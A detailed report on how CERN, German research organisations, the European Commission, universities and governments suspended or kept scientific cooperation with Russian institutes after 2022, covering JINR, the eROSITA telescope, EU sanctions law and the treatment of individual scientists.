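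The number of people involved makes "symbolic" hard to accept, whichever count is used. In October 2026, Hryn'ova wrote that over 240 JINR scientists had in-person access to CERN, which lets them live in Switzerland or France with their families. That may slightly overstate the number of scientists, because her paper, citing a CERN database consulted in November 2025, gives 244 "researchers and their family members" with access to the site. It lists another 80 researchers with access to CERN's computing systems. Physics World counts 321 JINR scientists associated with CERN in total.

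JINR has not answered the charges. It did not reply to Swissinfo, and its spokesman, Evgeniy Bragin, told Physics World that nobody in the administration could comment. Its director, Grigory Trubnikov, elsewhere presents the institute as a place where dozens of countries cooperate "despite any difficulties".

The physicists who wanted to keep the agreement defended the contact it allows. Rostovtsev, a member of Science4Peace, a group that opposes cutting scientific ties, hoped that JINR could remain a "window to the West" for Russian physicists. Supporters also pointed out that hundreds of Russian participants in CERN's experiments had signed an open letter against the war. Another member of the group argued that sanctions isolate Russian and Belarusian scientists and exclude them from international discussion without helping to bring about a ceasefire.

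Someone could accept Hryn'ova's evidence that JINR trains missile engineers and still think, for these reasons, that contact with its physicists was worth the risk. But the agreement preserves less contact than its supporters hoped, partly because of Russian policy. Meduza reports that Kovalchuk has forbidden staff of his Kurchatov Institute and affiliated institutes to take JINR posts as a way back into CERN. Those institutes employ most of the Russian specialists in the field, so the agreement mainly protects people who were already at JINR.

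### Ukraine's sanctions

Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR on 8 August 2025. Hryn'ova identifies the institute as the eighth entry in an appendix to Presidential Decree 595/2025. A notice by the law firm Akin Gump, *New Updates for 11-Aug-2025* (2025), confirms that the decree covered 18 individuals and 17 legal entities.

The package was aimed mainly at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. *Ukraine imposes sanctions against Rosatom and its global infrastructure* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2025) lists the seizure of Ukrainian nuclear power plants and the production of dual-use nuclear equipment among the grounds for the sanctions. The announcement does not mention JINR, so it is unclear which ground applied to the institute. Physics World attributes the decision to sanction JINR to its alleged links with military research.

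The sanctions include blocking assets, banning entry to Ukraine and restricting trade, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *President of Ukraine imposes new sanctions against individuals and companies* (2025). They probably had little direct effect, since Ukraine had already left JINR and does not control JINR's resort in Crimea. They did not end JINR's participation at CERN.

Hryn'ova wrote in October 2026 that no country except Ukraine had imposed sanctions on JINR. Her claim matches OpenSanctions' entry *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research*, which in January 2026 showed Ukraine's as the only official listing, though another government could have acted after that. The entry's other source is an unofficial database on North Korean sanctions evasion from the British think tank RUSI. The European Union has not listed JINR, but in 2025 it banned EU businesses from signing new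 contracts with companies in Dubna's special economic zone, which JINR helped to create.

### Legal form and military involvement

Sanctions lists do not separate JINR from the institutes that had to leave CERN. If military involvement had decided which institutes could stay, one would expect JINR to look clearly less involved than the excluded ones. The lists are only a rough measure of military involvement, because governments list institutions for different reasons and miss some altogether. The table uses the list that Hryn'ova compiled in October 2024, plus a separate OpenSanctions entry for the Moscow nuclear institute.

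| Institution | Sanctions by October 2024 | Outcome at CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of High Energy Physics, Protvino | EU, US, Switzerland, Ukraine | Excluded |
| Kurchatov Institute, Moscow | US, Ukraine | Excluded |
| Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics, Siberia | US | Excluded |
| St Petersburg State University | Ukraine | Excluded |
| Institute for Nuclear Research, Moscow | None | Excluded |
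| JINR, Dubna | None; Ukraine since August 2025 | Kept |

Neither JINR nor the Moscow nuclear institute was on any sanctions list when the Council voted, but the Kurchatov Institute was. Since August 2025, JINR has had the same status on these lists as St Petersburg State University. Hryn'ova did not examine the excluded institutes as closely as JINR, so her work cannot show whether they do more for the military than JINR does, and the Council has not published a comparison. The clearest difference is legal, since the excluded institutes are Russian while JINR belongs to several states.

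One could defend that distinction by saying that CERN was responding to aggression by a state, not to military research by its institutes. Ending the agreement would also have penalised scientists from JINR members that did not invade Ukraine, such as Armenia, Egypt and Vietnam. But this would be a better reason to protect those scientists than to keep an agreement with an institute whose staff is 93% Russian. CERN has about 60 cooperation agreements with non-member states (Mnich, 2024, *Report from CERN*), so it could have tried to arrange separate agreements for JINR's other members.

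## What did the German research organisations suspend?

One day after the invasion, Germany's main research organisations recommended freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions and companies, eleven days before the CERN Council adopted its first measures. Within about a week, German funders had halted joint projects, and a German telescope on a Russian satellite had stopped collecting data.

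### The statement of 25 February 2022

The Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany has ten members, and the DFG led it in 2022. The DFG, the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) and the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation mainly fund research and exchanges. The Max Planck Society, the Helmholtz Association, the Leibniz Association and the Fraunhofer Society run research institutes. The HRK represents the universities. The German Science and Humanities Council and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, advise on policy.

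The Alliance recommended freezing academic cooperation with "state institutions and business enterprises" in Russia, immediately and until further notice. The state runs most Russian universities and institutes, so the recommended freeze covered most research there, but not contact with individual scholars. The Alliance also recommended that German research funds should no longer benefit Russia, which left German teams free to keep their own share of joint grants. It advised against holding joint events, including meetings on research policy, and against starting new projects "at the present time".

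These were recommendations for each member to act on, and the Alliance promised to discuss further steps with the federal government.

The Alliance justified the freeze on the grounds that the invasion was an attack on freedom, democracy and self-determination, on which academic freedom depends. It did not claim that a freeze would shorten the war or accuse Russian institutes of military research. It wrote that only close international cooperation could overcome climate change, species extinction and infectious diseases, but made no exception for research on them.

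### Why the recommendation was close to binding

Some of the organisations that made the recommendation, including the DFG and the DAAD, also funded joint work. Once they stopped funding it, universities that relied on their grants had little choice about whether to continue. The HRK was more hesitant at first and, according to Research Professional News, planned to explore how relations with both Ukraine and Russia could continue. It later announced that German universities were suspending cooperation with Russia.

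The federal research ministry (BMBF) froze its own projects on the day of the Alliance's statement, then asked universities and research institutions to suspend their agreements with Russian partners as far as the law allowed, according to its *Sprachregelung zur weiteren Zusammenarbeit mit Russland und Belarus* (2022), which set out the government's agreed wording. The final decision remained with the scientific community because of academic freedom.

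KTH's *DESY facilities restrict access to state institutions in Russia and Belarus* (2022), a notice from the Swedish university to users of the German accelerator laboratory DESY, describes this request as a "directive" to all German research institutes.

The Alliance's advice also became stricter as institutes passed it on. On 28 February, the Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics announced in *Solidarity with people in Ukraine* (2022) that the Alliance "freezes" cooperation. Two days later, IWM, a Leibniz institute in Tübingen, suspended all academic cooperation with Russian state institutions (*Solidarity with Ukraine*, 2022). The German Physical Society (DPG), which does not belong to the Alliance, had also suspended its institutional cooperation by mid-March, according to its *Physics in times of war* (2022).

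### What the funders did

In 2021, the DFG renewed its joint programme with the Russian Science Foundation for another three years, according to Science|Business. In March 2022, it stopped processing proposals already submitted under the programme and refused renewals and bridge funding for running projects. The Czech science foundation (GACR) warned its applicants in *Information on DFG measures for cooperations with Russia* that the ban also covered proposals the DFG handled with other European funders.

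German project leaders had to decide whether their work was still feasible without Russian data and samples. The DFG stopped its own payments to Russian teams. Its limits on travel and visits applied even to projects with no Russian funder if anyone employed at a Russian institution took part. Researchers applying for a fellowship in Russia could choose another country instead. The DFG's rules did not forbid joint publications.

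The DAAD went further at first and then partly reversed itself. On 25 February, DAAD (2022) asked its project leaders to suspend joint events, including online ones, and exchanges of students and staff in both directions. Russians already in Germany could keep their scholarships. Four days later, in its *Klarstellung* ("clarification") (2022), the DAAD told universities that they could continue to admit Russian students and researchers, provided that these were not officials of their home universities. Germans were still not to travel to Russia for projects, and Russian universities were to receive no DAAD money.

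The DAAD said that Russian academics bore no collective responsibility for the war and that many had opposed it at great personal risk. It wanted to keep routes to Germany open, especially for critics of the Russian government, while sending a clear political signal. The change affected many people, because the DAAD had about 750 cooperation projects with Russia, according to WSWS (2022), a socialist news site that opposed the freeze.

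### What the institutes and universities did

Martin Stratmann, the president of the Max Planck Society, recommended that its institutes stop all cooperation with Russia for the time being, according to MPI CEC's *Solidarity with Ukraine*. UkraiNet reports that he described the German response as sanctions in research. However, the freeze lacked the legal force of a sanctions listing.

DESY, which belongs to the Helmholtz Association, took some of the harshest measures. From 2 March 2022, it denied anyone from a Russian or Belarusian institute, regardless of nationality, access to its computers and both on-site and remote access to its experiments. DESY's *Measures in response to Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022) also barred its staff from conferences whose organisers had announced a speaker from a Russian institute.

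DESY also suspended publications involving Russian institutes, including finished but unpublished papers. This could hold up a German physicist's paper because a co-author worked in Novosibirsk. CERN was more lenient towards existing partners at the time.

DESY called its measures a suspension, but they soon became harder to undo. In a later statement, *Ukraine war*, DESY said it would reorganise the projects and staff them with new partners from Europe. A Russian institute that returned after the freeze might therefore find that another group had taken over its work. DESY also said it would keep up contacts with individual Russian scientists.

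Universities had to deal with students as well as research projects:

- Humboldt University of Berlin suspended its agreements, exchange programmes and joint research, and stopped ordering research equipment from Russia. Russian students enrolled there were unaffected (Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Humboldt-Universität setzt Kooperationen mit russischen Partnerinstitutionen aus*).
- The Technical University of Berlin stopped payments to Russia, and stopped granting scientists there the right to use its research results, according to Research Professional News.
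- The University of Tübingen stopped joint research and conferences, and no longer sent its own students to Russia.

The research ministry continued to honour its treaties, which protected Russia's place in two large facilities in Germany, the particle accelerator complex FAIR and the X-ray laser European XFEL.

### The eROSITA telescope

eROSITA is an X-ray telescope from the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics (MPE) near Munich. It flies on a Russian satellite, Spektr-RG, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, next to a Russian X-ray telescope called ART-XC. The German and Russian space agencies agreed on the mission in 2007, as Schwope and Lamer recount in *Beteiligung des AIP an eROSITA in der Missionsphase*. Germany supplied eROSITA, while Russia supplied the satellite and the launch and ran the observatory.

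eROSITA was launched in July 2019 and was meant to scan the whole sky eight times in four years. According to *The SRG/eROSITA all-sky survey* (2024), the aim was to detect at least 100,000 clusters of galaxies. Astronomers can study how such clusters have grown over time to learn about dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion.

On 26 February 2022, the day after the Alliance's statement, the eROSITA telescope was put into safe mode, a standard and reversible state in which it takes no data (Kruesi, 2022). MPE's *Statement on the status of the eROSITA instrument aboard Spektr-RG (SRG)* (2022) attributes this to "the recommendation to freeze co-operation with Russia". Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had sent Russia the formal notice, according to Interfax's *Roscosmos itself may switch on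 eROSITA telescope, turned off at Germany's request* (2022).

According to a post attributed to Rogozin, Russian specialists switched the telescope off at Germany's request. This is plausible, because mission control is in Moscow and uses Russian antennas. Most likely, the German side decided and Russian controllers helped to carry it out. It is unclear from these accounts who made the decision or whether the government ordered it. The telescope was switched off before DLR ended all its joint projects with Russian institutions on 3 March (DLR, 2022).

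eROSITA had completed about 4.4 of its eight planned scans of the sky when observations stopped. Each scan adds observing time, which reveals fainter objects. Ramos-Ceja, Lamer and colleagues (2026) combined three scans in *The SRG/eROSITA All-Sky Survey DR2* and could detect sources little more than half as bright as the faintest detectable in the first scan alone. The missing scans would have revealed still fainter sources and given astronomers more chances to see sources change over time.

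But much of the science survived. Ramos-Ceja and colleagues' catalogue contains nearly two million sources in half the sky. *Cataclysmic Variables from XMM-Newton and eROSITA* (2026) puts the total from the first four scans at about three million, and calls those scans the most comprehensive view of the sky in low-energy X-rays so far.

Germany might have completed the survey if it had left eROSITA on. ART-XC, which points in the same direction as eROSITA, had made eight full scans of the sky by the end of 2025, according to Interfax's *Spektr-RG space telescope completes main research program* (2026). The satellite carrying both telescopes therefore kept scanning the sky while eROSITA was off, though nobody can know whether eROSITA would have worked for that long.

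Another gap in the data is harder to blame on the freeze. Under a 2009 agreement, German scientists own the data for one half of the sky and Russian scientists own the other. The German team has published most of its share, but the Russian team has released no equivalent catalogues. Doroshenko (2026), in *ePNGCAT*, tried to fill the gap by extracting sources from a colour picture of the whole sky that both teams released to the press in 2020. He recovered about 63,000, but the picture is a poor substitute for the data. In one test field where the German catalogue lists 694 sources, he found 29. Doroshenko does not attribute the Russian team's failure to publish to the freeze. According to Schwope and Lamer, the close exchange between German scientists and the Space Research Institute in Moscow about calibrating the telescope and choosing targets did end on 26 February 2022.

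In June 2022, Rogozin announced on television that he had ordered work to begin on restarting the eROSITA telescope. He said the people who had shut it down had no moral right to halt research for humankind because of their "pro-fascist views" (DW's *Russia plans to restart German telescope unilaterally*, 2022). Russian scientists opposed him. Rashid Sunyaev, the mission's scientific director, warned that the telescope could break down if Russia restarted it without German consent, and that acting alone would deepen mistrust. Lev Zelyony of the Space Research Institute said that all the institute's scientists strongly objected, according to Gizmodo.

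Rogozin's legal position was also weak. *Russia wants to restart Germany's black-hole searching space telescope* (Pultarova, 2022) cites the space lawyer Christopher Johnson, who explained that Russia is the registered owner of the satellite but Germany still owns the telescope. In his view, Russia had no right to explore space with another state's instrument.

eROSITA remained in safe mode. In November 2022, the German institute began a technical check of its condition, as MPE (2022) announced in a second statement under the same title, so it had not yet given up on the telescope. It had hoped in March to return to normal operations as soon as possible. By 2026, Doroshenko was writing that the survey "can now be considered complete". The switch-off was technically reversible, but nobody reversed it.

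### Objections inside Germany

Some of the clearest reservations about the freeze came from people whose organisations were applying it. Hans-Christian Pape, the president of the Humboldt Foundation, told Research Professional News that Russia's behaviour had forced a reaction that also hurt members of the foundation's network who believed in freedom and dialogue. Lawrence, Meyer and Renn, the directors of a sustainability institute in Potsdam, suspended cooperation but hoped to change the policy again "in the near future" (*Statement by the Board of Directors of the IASS*, 2022).

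WSWS rejected the freeze more fundamentally. It argued that the DAAD's demands endangered university exchange between the two countries, and it criticised Stratmann for announcing that he would not tolerate staff who publicly supported Putin. The DAAD had already softened its rules on Russian students, which met part of the objection, but it had not reopened institutional exchanges with Russian universities.

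### The freeze in 2026

The freeze is still in place. The DFG announces no joint calls with Russian funders, and the HRK has kept its notice of suspension online. The Russian authorities also prompted the DFG to close its Moscow office in April 2022, so even if the German organisations lifted the freeze, they would need Russian consent to restore what they had before.

In its statement, the Alliance set no conditions for resuming cooperation, and neither did the DFG, the DAAD or the research ministry when they announced their measures. The ministry said that it supported efforts to end the war and restore Ukraine's territorial integrity, but it did not promise to resume cooperation if those efforts succeeded. The DFG's later advice, *Dealing with Risks in International Research Cooperation* (2023), does not settle what the conditions would be. It favours assessment and reflection over "red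 lines".

The German organisations set no date for reviewing the freeze, so it can go on for years without anyone having to defend it again. CERN's break was less open-ended because CERN had to make a decision by its renewal deadlines.

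## What did other governments, funders and universities do?

The European Commission's decision reached well beyond the German freeze because its research programme connects universities in every EU country. On 2 March 2022, the research commissioner ruled out further projects with Russian entities. Two days later, the European Commission (2022) announced that it would sign no new contracts or agreements with Russian organisations under Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020. It also suspended payments to Russian partners under existing contracts and began reviewing every ongoing project that included a Russian partner.

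The lost payments were probably small, since Russian researchers had received little from Horizon 2020. The review mattered more because it made the Russian partners' place in the projects uncertain. For example, if a consortium had ten institutes, one of them in Moscow, the Commission kept paying the other nine, but they did not know whether they would have to finish the project without the Moscow institute.

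Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, announced a suspension but said it was time to "put an end to our research cooperation with Russia", which would go further. The suspension applied to Russian organisations, not to Russian citizens. The Commission had not yet decided what to do about Belarus.

### Universities and academies

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was among the first institutions to end a Russian partnership. On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began, it announced that it was ending its cooperation with the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a university near Moscow founded in 2011. By 2020 Skoltech had 14 research centres in fields that included artificial intelligence, energy and neurobiology, according to T-invariant's *Scientific Front*. Philips, Bosch and other Western companies broke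 their contracts with Skoltech in spring 2022.

MIT left Skoltech before any sanctions listing forced it to, which let it decide when and how to go. The US Treasury sanctioned Skoltech almost six months later, in August 2022, and MIT would then have had little choice. LB.ua reported in November 2026 that Ukrainian military intelligence had accused Skoltech of developing anti-icing coatings for drones and methods for making aircraft turbine blades.

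The Czech Academy of Sciences, which has 54 institutes, made a broader decision on 3 March 2022 to terminate or suspend its contracts with institutions in Russia and Belarus and stop its other scientific activities there (Czech Academy of Sciences, *The CAS suspends or ends scientific activities in Russia and Belarus*, 2022). Its leadership called it unacceptable to work with institutions from countries that "do not respect the fundamental values of the civilised world". Taken literally, that test would rule out partners in many other countries, but the announcement covered only these two. Unlike the German organisations, the academy set a minimum condition for restoring relations, which was that Russia and Belarus stop their aggression.

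The Czech Technical University in Prague (ČVUT) suspended all its research agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutions in March 2022. It also banned its staff and students from travelling to the two countries for research or study, stopped selling licences and patents there, and stopped taking in scientists from either country. The rector exempted people fleeing the Putin and Lukashenko regimes.

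### National governments

The US government issued guidance in June 2022 on winding down research cooperation with Russia. In July 2026, the US Defense Department put more than 30 Russian institutes on a list of organisations it considers a threat to national security and banned cooperation with them and their employees, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in Censor.net's *ГУР викрило 17 російських учених, які працюють на ВПК РФ* (2026). The ban presumably applies to researchers funded by the department, since it has no general authority over universities.

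The UK sanctioned few Russian research bodies. It sanctioned the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) in May 2022, but by T-invariant's count it had sanctioned only one research institute by late 2025. British law therefore left most decisions about Russian institutes to the universities.

Russia also restricted contact. In March 2026 its science ministry sent universities and institutes a letter telling them not to let their scientists accept invitations to 49 "unfriendly" countries, including the United States, Japan and the EU's members, without first checking whether the trip was advisable. The ministry wanted to detect "possible politicisation" of the invitations. El Español's *Rusia cambia de aliados* (2026) calls this a ban in its headline, but the letter it describes requires vetting. According to El Español, one influence on the decision was the arrest in Poland of a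 Russian archaeologist whom Ukraine wanted over excavations in Crimea.

A European boycott could deprive a Russian institute of particular partners, but other countries remained open to its scientists. In 2024 and 2025 Moscow State University and the Higher School of Economics steered their staff towards Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and trips to Iran also increased in 2025. These trips were often poor substitutes for travel to the West, because the destinations had little to do with the travellers' research. An analyst of Russian universities told T-invariant anonymously that links with China were replacing some of the lost Western ones.

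| Body and date | What it cut | What it exempted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, February 2022 | Its partnership with Skoltech | None mentioned by T-invariant | The university |
| European Commission, March 2022 | New Horizon Europe contracts with Russian organisations, and payments under existing ones | Running projects, pending a review | The Commission |
| Czech Academy of Sciences, March 2022 | Contracts with Russian and Belarusian institutions, and other activities there | None, but contracts could be suspended instead of terminated | The academy's leadership |
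| Czech Technical University, March 2022 | Research agreements, travel, licence sales and hosting of scientists | People fleeing the two regimes | The rector |
| UK government, from May 2022 | Dealings with listed bodies, including MIPT | Bodies not on the list | The government |
| Russian science ministry, March 2026 | Unvetted trips to 49 countries | Trips that pass the check | The ministry, with checks by home institutions |
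| US Defense Department, July 2026 | Cooperation with over 30 institutes and their staff | Institutes not on the list | The department |

### How sanctions law differs from a university's choice

A university must comply with a sanctions listing even if its rector values working with the listed institute. Anyone may legally work with an institute that no government has listed, so only a university's own policy prevents its staff from doing so.

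What a university must stop doing depends on the list. EU law has two kinds of listing that matter here, as Hrubeš (2026), in *Vědci ČVUT publikovali s ruskými ústavy, kterým EU zmrazila majetek*, explains:

- **An asset freeze**, under Regulation 269/2014. It freezes a listed institute's money and other economic resources, and nobody subject to EU law may make such resources available to the institute.
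- **An export restriction**, under Regulation 833/2014. It limits the dual-use goods and advanced technology that anyone may export to a listed institute.

An asset freeze makes it almost impossible to work with an institute, because most joint projects involve money, equipment or samples. An export restriction allows more collaboration. For example, a mathematician could presumably still hold a number theory seminar with the institute, provided the seminar involved no controlled technology.

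EU law also bans "technical assistance", which the Czech education ministry, MŠMT, tells universities includes instruction, advice, training and passing on working knowledge, even by word of mouth. Following an interpretation by the European Commission, the ministry warns that the ban can extend to university teaching and support for applied research. The Czech Technical University's *Information for Students from RUS and BLR* accordingly refers to a list of critical study programmes, drawn up under a 2024 rector's order, for applicants from Russia and Belarus. The university's voluntary break dealt mainly with institutions, but it describes the EU rules as applying to citizens of the two countries, so the law pushed it towards treating people according to nationality.

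Governments have differed in which Russian research bodies they list. By late 2025, T-invariant found 53 of them on at least one Western list, including 17 universities and 34 research institutes. The United States had listed 33 of those institutes, Japan 16, Switzerland 14 and the EU 12. Canada often listed a single laboratory or centre rather than the whole university. A project that could expose an American physicist to prosecution might therefore be legal for a British one.

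Governments' reasons for sanctioning one institute and not another are often unclear. T-invariant found no sanctions on Dubna State University, even though its graduates work for the city's missile makers. Oleg Itskhoki, an economist at Harvard, thinks the US government was mainly targeting Russia's energy revenue and that the research bodies on its lists were included "largely by accident".

The US added the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow, known mainly for fundamental physics, to its list in September 2022, and the EU added it to its own that December. Some of the institute's staff blame a letter supporting the war that appeared on its website in March 2022, signed by 287 of its more than 1,500 employees. Others point to its applied work on lasers and quantum optics. Its director, Nikolai Kolachevsky, told its academic council that the institute carried out orders for the defence ministry,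 which would also be ample grounds for a listing. T-invariant could not establish which explanation was right.

### The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology

The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) was the only Russian university under Western sanctions before the full-scale invasion. The US Commerce Department listed it on 25 November 2021 for involvement in developing military technology. Canada, the UK and New Zealand followed in the first half of 2022. The US Treasury added its own sanctions over drones in August 2022, and Switzerland and Japan sanctioned MIPT in 2023.

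The EU probably sanctioned the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) twice, first by restricting exports to it and later by freezing its assets. T-invariant dates the EU's sanctions on MIPT to 25 February 2022, while Interfax reported on 23 April 2026 that the EU had just imposed restrictions on it in its 20th sanctions package. The later measure was probably an asset freeze because Interfax quotes the EU's reasons for sanctioning MIPT, and the EU gives individual reasons when it freezes an institution's assets.

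From February 2022, a Spanish university that wanted to keep a joint project with MIPT on fluid dynamics would have had to withhold controlled equipment and related technical assistance, but it could still have worked on theory. If the 2026 listing is an asset freeze, then from that April the university could no longer pay MIPT or give it anything of economic value, however harmless the research. An American university would have faced similarly severe restrictions since August 2022, when the Treasury listed MIPT. For more than three and a half years, European universities were probably free to do things with MIPT that American ones were not.

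The EU's reasons, according to Interfax, are that MIPT has launched specialised programmes in drone technology, conducts state-funded research on drones and works with companies that make them. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, names Almaz-Antey, Kronstadt and Geoscan among those companies. T-invariant reports that MIPT is to receive 830 million roubles in 2026 for projects combining drones and artificial intelligence, the largest grant to any university for this purpose. Ukrainian military intelligence says that MIPT also develops computer vision with a holding company of the state arms conglomerate Rostec. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making such accusations, but the Russian funding gives this accusation some support.

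MIPT's rector, Dmitry Livanov, told the Russian news outlet RBC that the EU was putting political pressure on academic life and trying to cut young researchers off from the global scientific conversation. In the published remarks, he did not dispute the drone programmes. He said students and staff saw the listing as extra motivation to develop Russian technology faster.

Sanctions had already hurt MIPT by then. According to RBC, Livanov said in 2025 that many foreign journals refused its papers and that its publications had fallen by 20–25%. He blamed strict sanctions lists such as the US Treasury's. He had reason to stress the damage, and some of the decline may have come from the wider break in cooperation, which would have reduced joint papers even if MIPT had not been sanctioned.

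### The Czech papers

In November 2026 Karel Hrubeš of the Czech news site Odkryto.cz reported that physicists at the Czech Technical University had continued to publish with Russian institutes under EU sanctions. He checked four papers from 2025 and 2026 against the EU's sanctions lists. Some co-authors worked at institutes whose assets the EU had frozen or to which it had restricted exports of sensitive technology. One worked at an institute belonging to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. According to Odkryto.cz (2026), the EU had imposed at least one of the freezes about two years before the paper came out.

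The rector at the time, Vojtěch Petráček, had said in March 2022 that the university "cannot and must not cooperate" with such a country. The physicists may not have broken his order, however. Hrubeš and the university say it suspended agreements and banned research funding, travel and visits. Two physicists can write a paper by email without any of these, so the order left open one of the most common forms of cooperation, and one of the hardest for a university to notice.

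The university's management did not know about the papers until the journalists asked. It then said it was preparing a directive, according to Hrubeš (2026), in *ČVUT chystá směrnici. Školám chybí kontrola, říká Plaga*. Martin Churavý, of the university's external relations department, said the directive should keep the university's name off papers with co-authors from institutions on sanctions lists. He called the issue complicated because academic freedom belongs to the individual researcher, and said the current management took it seriously.

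A physicist could comply with a rule about the university's name by leaving it off the paper, while continuing the research and the contact with the listed institute. Whether the directive allows this will depend on its final wording.

### Does co-signing a paper break the law?

Working with a sanctioned Russian institute does not automatically break the rules, according to Matěj Ondřej Havel, who chairs the Czech parliament's committee on science and education. He told Hrubeš (2026), in *Sněmovní výbor bude řešit spolupráci vědců ČVUT se sankcionovanými ruskými ústavy*, that it depends on the institute and on which sanctions list it appears. He was most concerned about institutes under an asset freeze. He said it was up to the university and the Czech sanctions authority, the Financial Analytical Office, to decide whether physicists at the Czech Technical University (ČVUT) had broken the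 rules.

Havel's reading fits the Czech authorities' explanation of the rules, which restrict what people may give a listed institute. A name on a paper gives the institute nothing of obvious economic value, but the work behind the paper might. A Czech laboratory that lent an instrument to an institute under an asset freeze, or gave it free measuring time, could be making an economic resource available. A Czech engineer who explained to colleagues at a Russian institute how to build a device from controlled parts could be providing technical assistance. Two theorists who exchanged equations about basic physics and published in a free journal would be much harder to prosecute. These examples are inferences from the rules, and a court might interpret them differently.

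The Financial Analytical Office advises universities to distinguish between basic and applied research. A presentation by its official Mikešová also recommends naming someone responsible for compliance, and warns universities not to rely on declarations by staff and students or on contract clauses promising to respect sanctions. MŠMT warns that violating sanctions can lead to heavy fines and, for the people involved, criminal prosecution.

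Open-access journals, which charge authors so that anyone can read their papers free, often ask for $2,500 or more. Researchers at Sumy State University in Ukraine argue that such a fee could breach financial sanctions if a sanctioned person or a Russian state institution paid it through Western banks, as tportal's *Putinove kćeri su na crnoj listi, ali i dalje prolaze na Zapadu* reports. They counted 76 papers published since 2022 by eight Russians who are personally under sanctions, including Putin's two daughters. Publishers in the United States accounted for 57% of the papers. Whether anyone broke the law depends on who paid the fees and how. The Sumy team is preparing complaints to sanctions authorities in the United States, the UK, Switzerland and the EU.

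Anna Kuzemko, a Ukrainian vegetation scientist, told LB.ua that she and her colleagues are not allowed to publish with anyone affiliated with a Russian institution. She said that scientists in the Baltic countries and Poland face a similar ban. She did not cite a law, so the ban in those countries may come from employers or funders.

A flat ban on shared authorship is easier to check than the EU's rules, because the affiliations are printed on the paper. It can also lead researchers to leave out data. Kuzemko's study of European meadows drew on more than 300,000 vegetation records, about 6,000 of them from Russia. She asked four Russian scientists who expected to be co-authors to leave out their affiliations. One agreed. Another replied that a presidential grant had paid for his data and that he had to acknowledge it. She eventually removed the Russian records from the study.

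### Who checks

In the Czech Republic, the industry ministry licenses exports of dual-use technology and the Financial Analytical Office coordinates sanctions, but the office had no record of similar cases in science. Havel inferred from this that probably nobody monitors such papers systematically. He said universities are primarily responsible for complying, and he wanted the Czech Science Foundation and other public funders to set clear conditions for work with sanctioned bodies and to make universities screen foreign partners.

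The education minister, Robert Plaga, said he did not want to intrude on universities' autonomy, but he called the case another argument for his planned higher-education law. He said the current law, almost thirty years old, gave universities great freedom without adequate management and control systems. His ministry is trying to explain the rules to universities, he said, and is also concerned about cooperation with China.

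A university could easily compare the affiliations on its new papers with the EU's lists, much as Hrubeš did, and ask the authors about any match. It would still have to find out what they had shared with their Russian colleagues, because author lists don't record that. The parliamentary committee put the case on its agenda for 9 December 2026.

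## How were individual Russian scientists treated?

Most Western institutions aimed their measures at Russian institutes and promised to keep working with individual Russians. At CERN, the outcome for physicists from Russian institutes depended mainly on whether they found an employer elsewhere.

### What institutions promised individuals

CERN's affiliation rule applied regardless of citizenship. Mykola Semenyakin, a Ukrainian, was months away from a doctorate in mathematical physics at Skoltech when Russia invaded. According to Physics Today's *In Ukraine, science will need rebuilding postwar* (2022), he flew to the Netherlands that night and arranged to finish his thesis in Leiden. Had he stayed at Skoltech, his Ukrainian citizenship would not have helped him get a contract at CERN after March 2022, although a Russian colleague employed in Leiden could have had one.

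German organisations and the European Commission also distinguished between people and institutes. Peter-André Alt, the HRK's president, urged researchers "not to cut ties" and said they could continue private research with Russian colleagues, many of whom opposed Putin, Science|Business reported. The DFG expressed solidarity with its long-standing partners at Russian institutions. But the HRK's measures included ending exchanges of scientists and students, so the freeze also affected individuals.

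Helmut Dosch, the head of DESY, told Physics Today that the laboratory was keeping in touch with scientists in Russia who had spoken out against the war. He assumed that the secret service was watching and worried that a scientist accused of treason might disappear. Yet DESY's formal measures cut off everyone at Russian institutes from its computers and experiments, including opponents of the war.

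The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP), which sponsors conferences worldwide, rejected the affiliation rule. Its president and secretary-general explain in Albrecht, Ali and colleagues' *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) that no conference it supports may bar a scientist because of nationality or affiliation. In July 2022, its General Assembly let scientists attend conferences with IUPAP as their affiliation, provided they were committed to resolving conflicts democratically and did not actively support the war. CERN set no such test of opinion, so even a supporter of the war could stay by moving to a French university, and opposing the war did not exempt a scientist in Novosibirsk from exclusion.

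Most journals did not take sides. The American Physical Society (APS) told Physics Today that it had no plans for sanctions and would let authors list a home address or no affiliation if every co-author agreed. Panellists in a discussion reported by APS also favoured staying in contact with Russian scientists. Ukrainian journals, by contrast, rejected authors with Russian affiliations.

### Who could stay at CERN

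CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation* explains that the Users Office would update the record of a physicist who found a new employer, without interrupting the contract, provided the new institute met the usual conditions. Otherwise, the contract ended automatically when the agreement between CERN and the physicist's country expired.

Physicists who lived near Geneva then lost the right to stay there and had to hand back their Swiss or French residence cards, even if the cards had not expired. CERN could ask the Swiss authorities for a two-month "courtesy period" so that a family could settle its affairs, but the physicist had to request it at least two months before the contract ended. Anyone who wanted to stay longer had to apply for a work or residence permit, or for asylum. CERN warned that Switzerland and France were very strict with people from outside the EU and its free-trade partners.

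A decade in Geneva on a CERN card was not enough to qualify a scientist for Swiss citizenship. Those years count towards the ten that Switzerland requires, but only people with a settlement permit can apply, and a CERN card is not equivalent to one.

CERN and its physicists spent more than two years helping scientists find posts. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, told Physics Today that they had identified a few dozen scientists who could not return to Russia or did not want to. Some had signed statements against the government. "In a few cases it would have been a personal tragedy," he said. CERN also gave priority to scientists essential to running the accelerator or the experiments.

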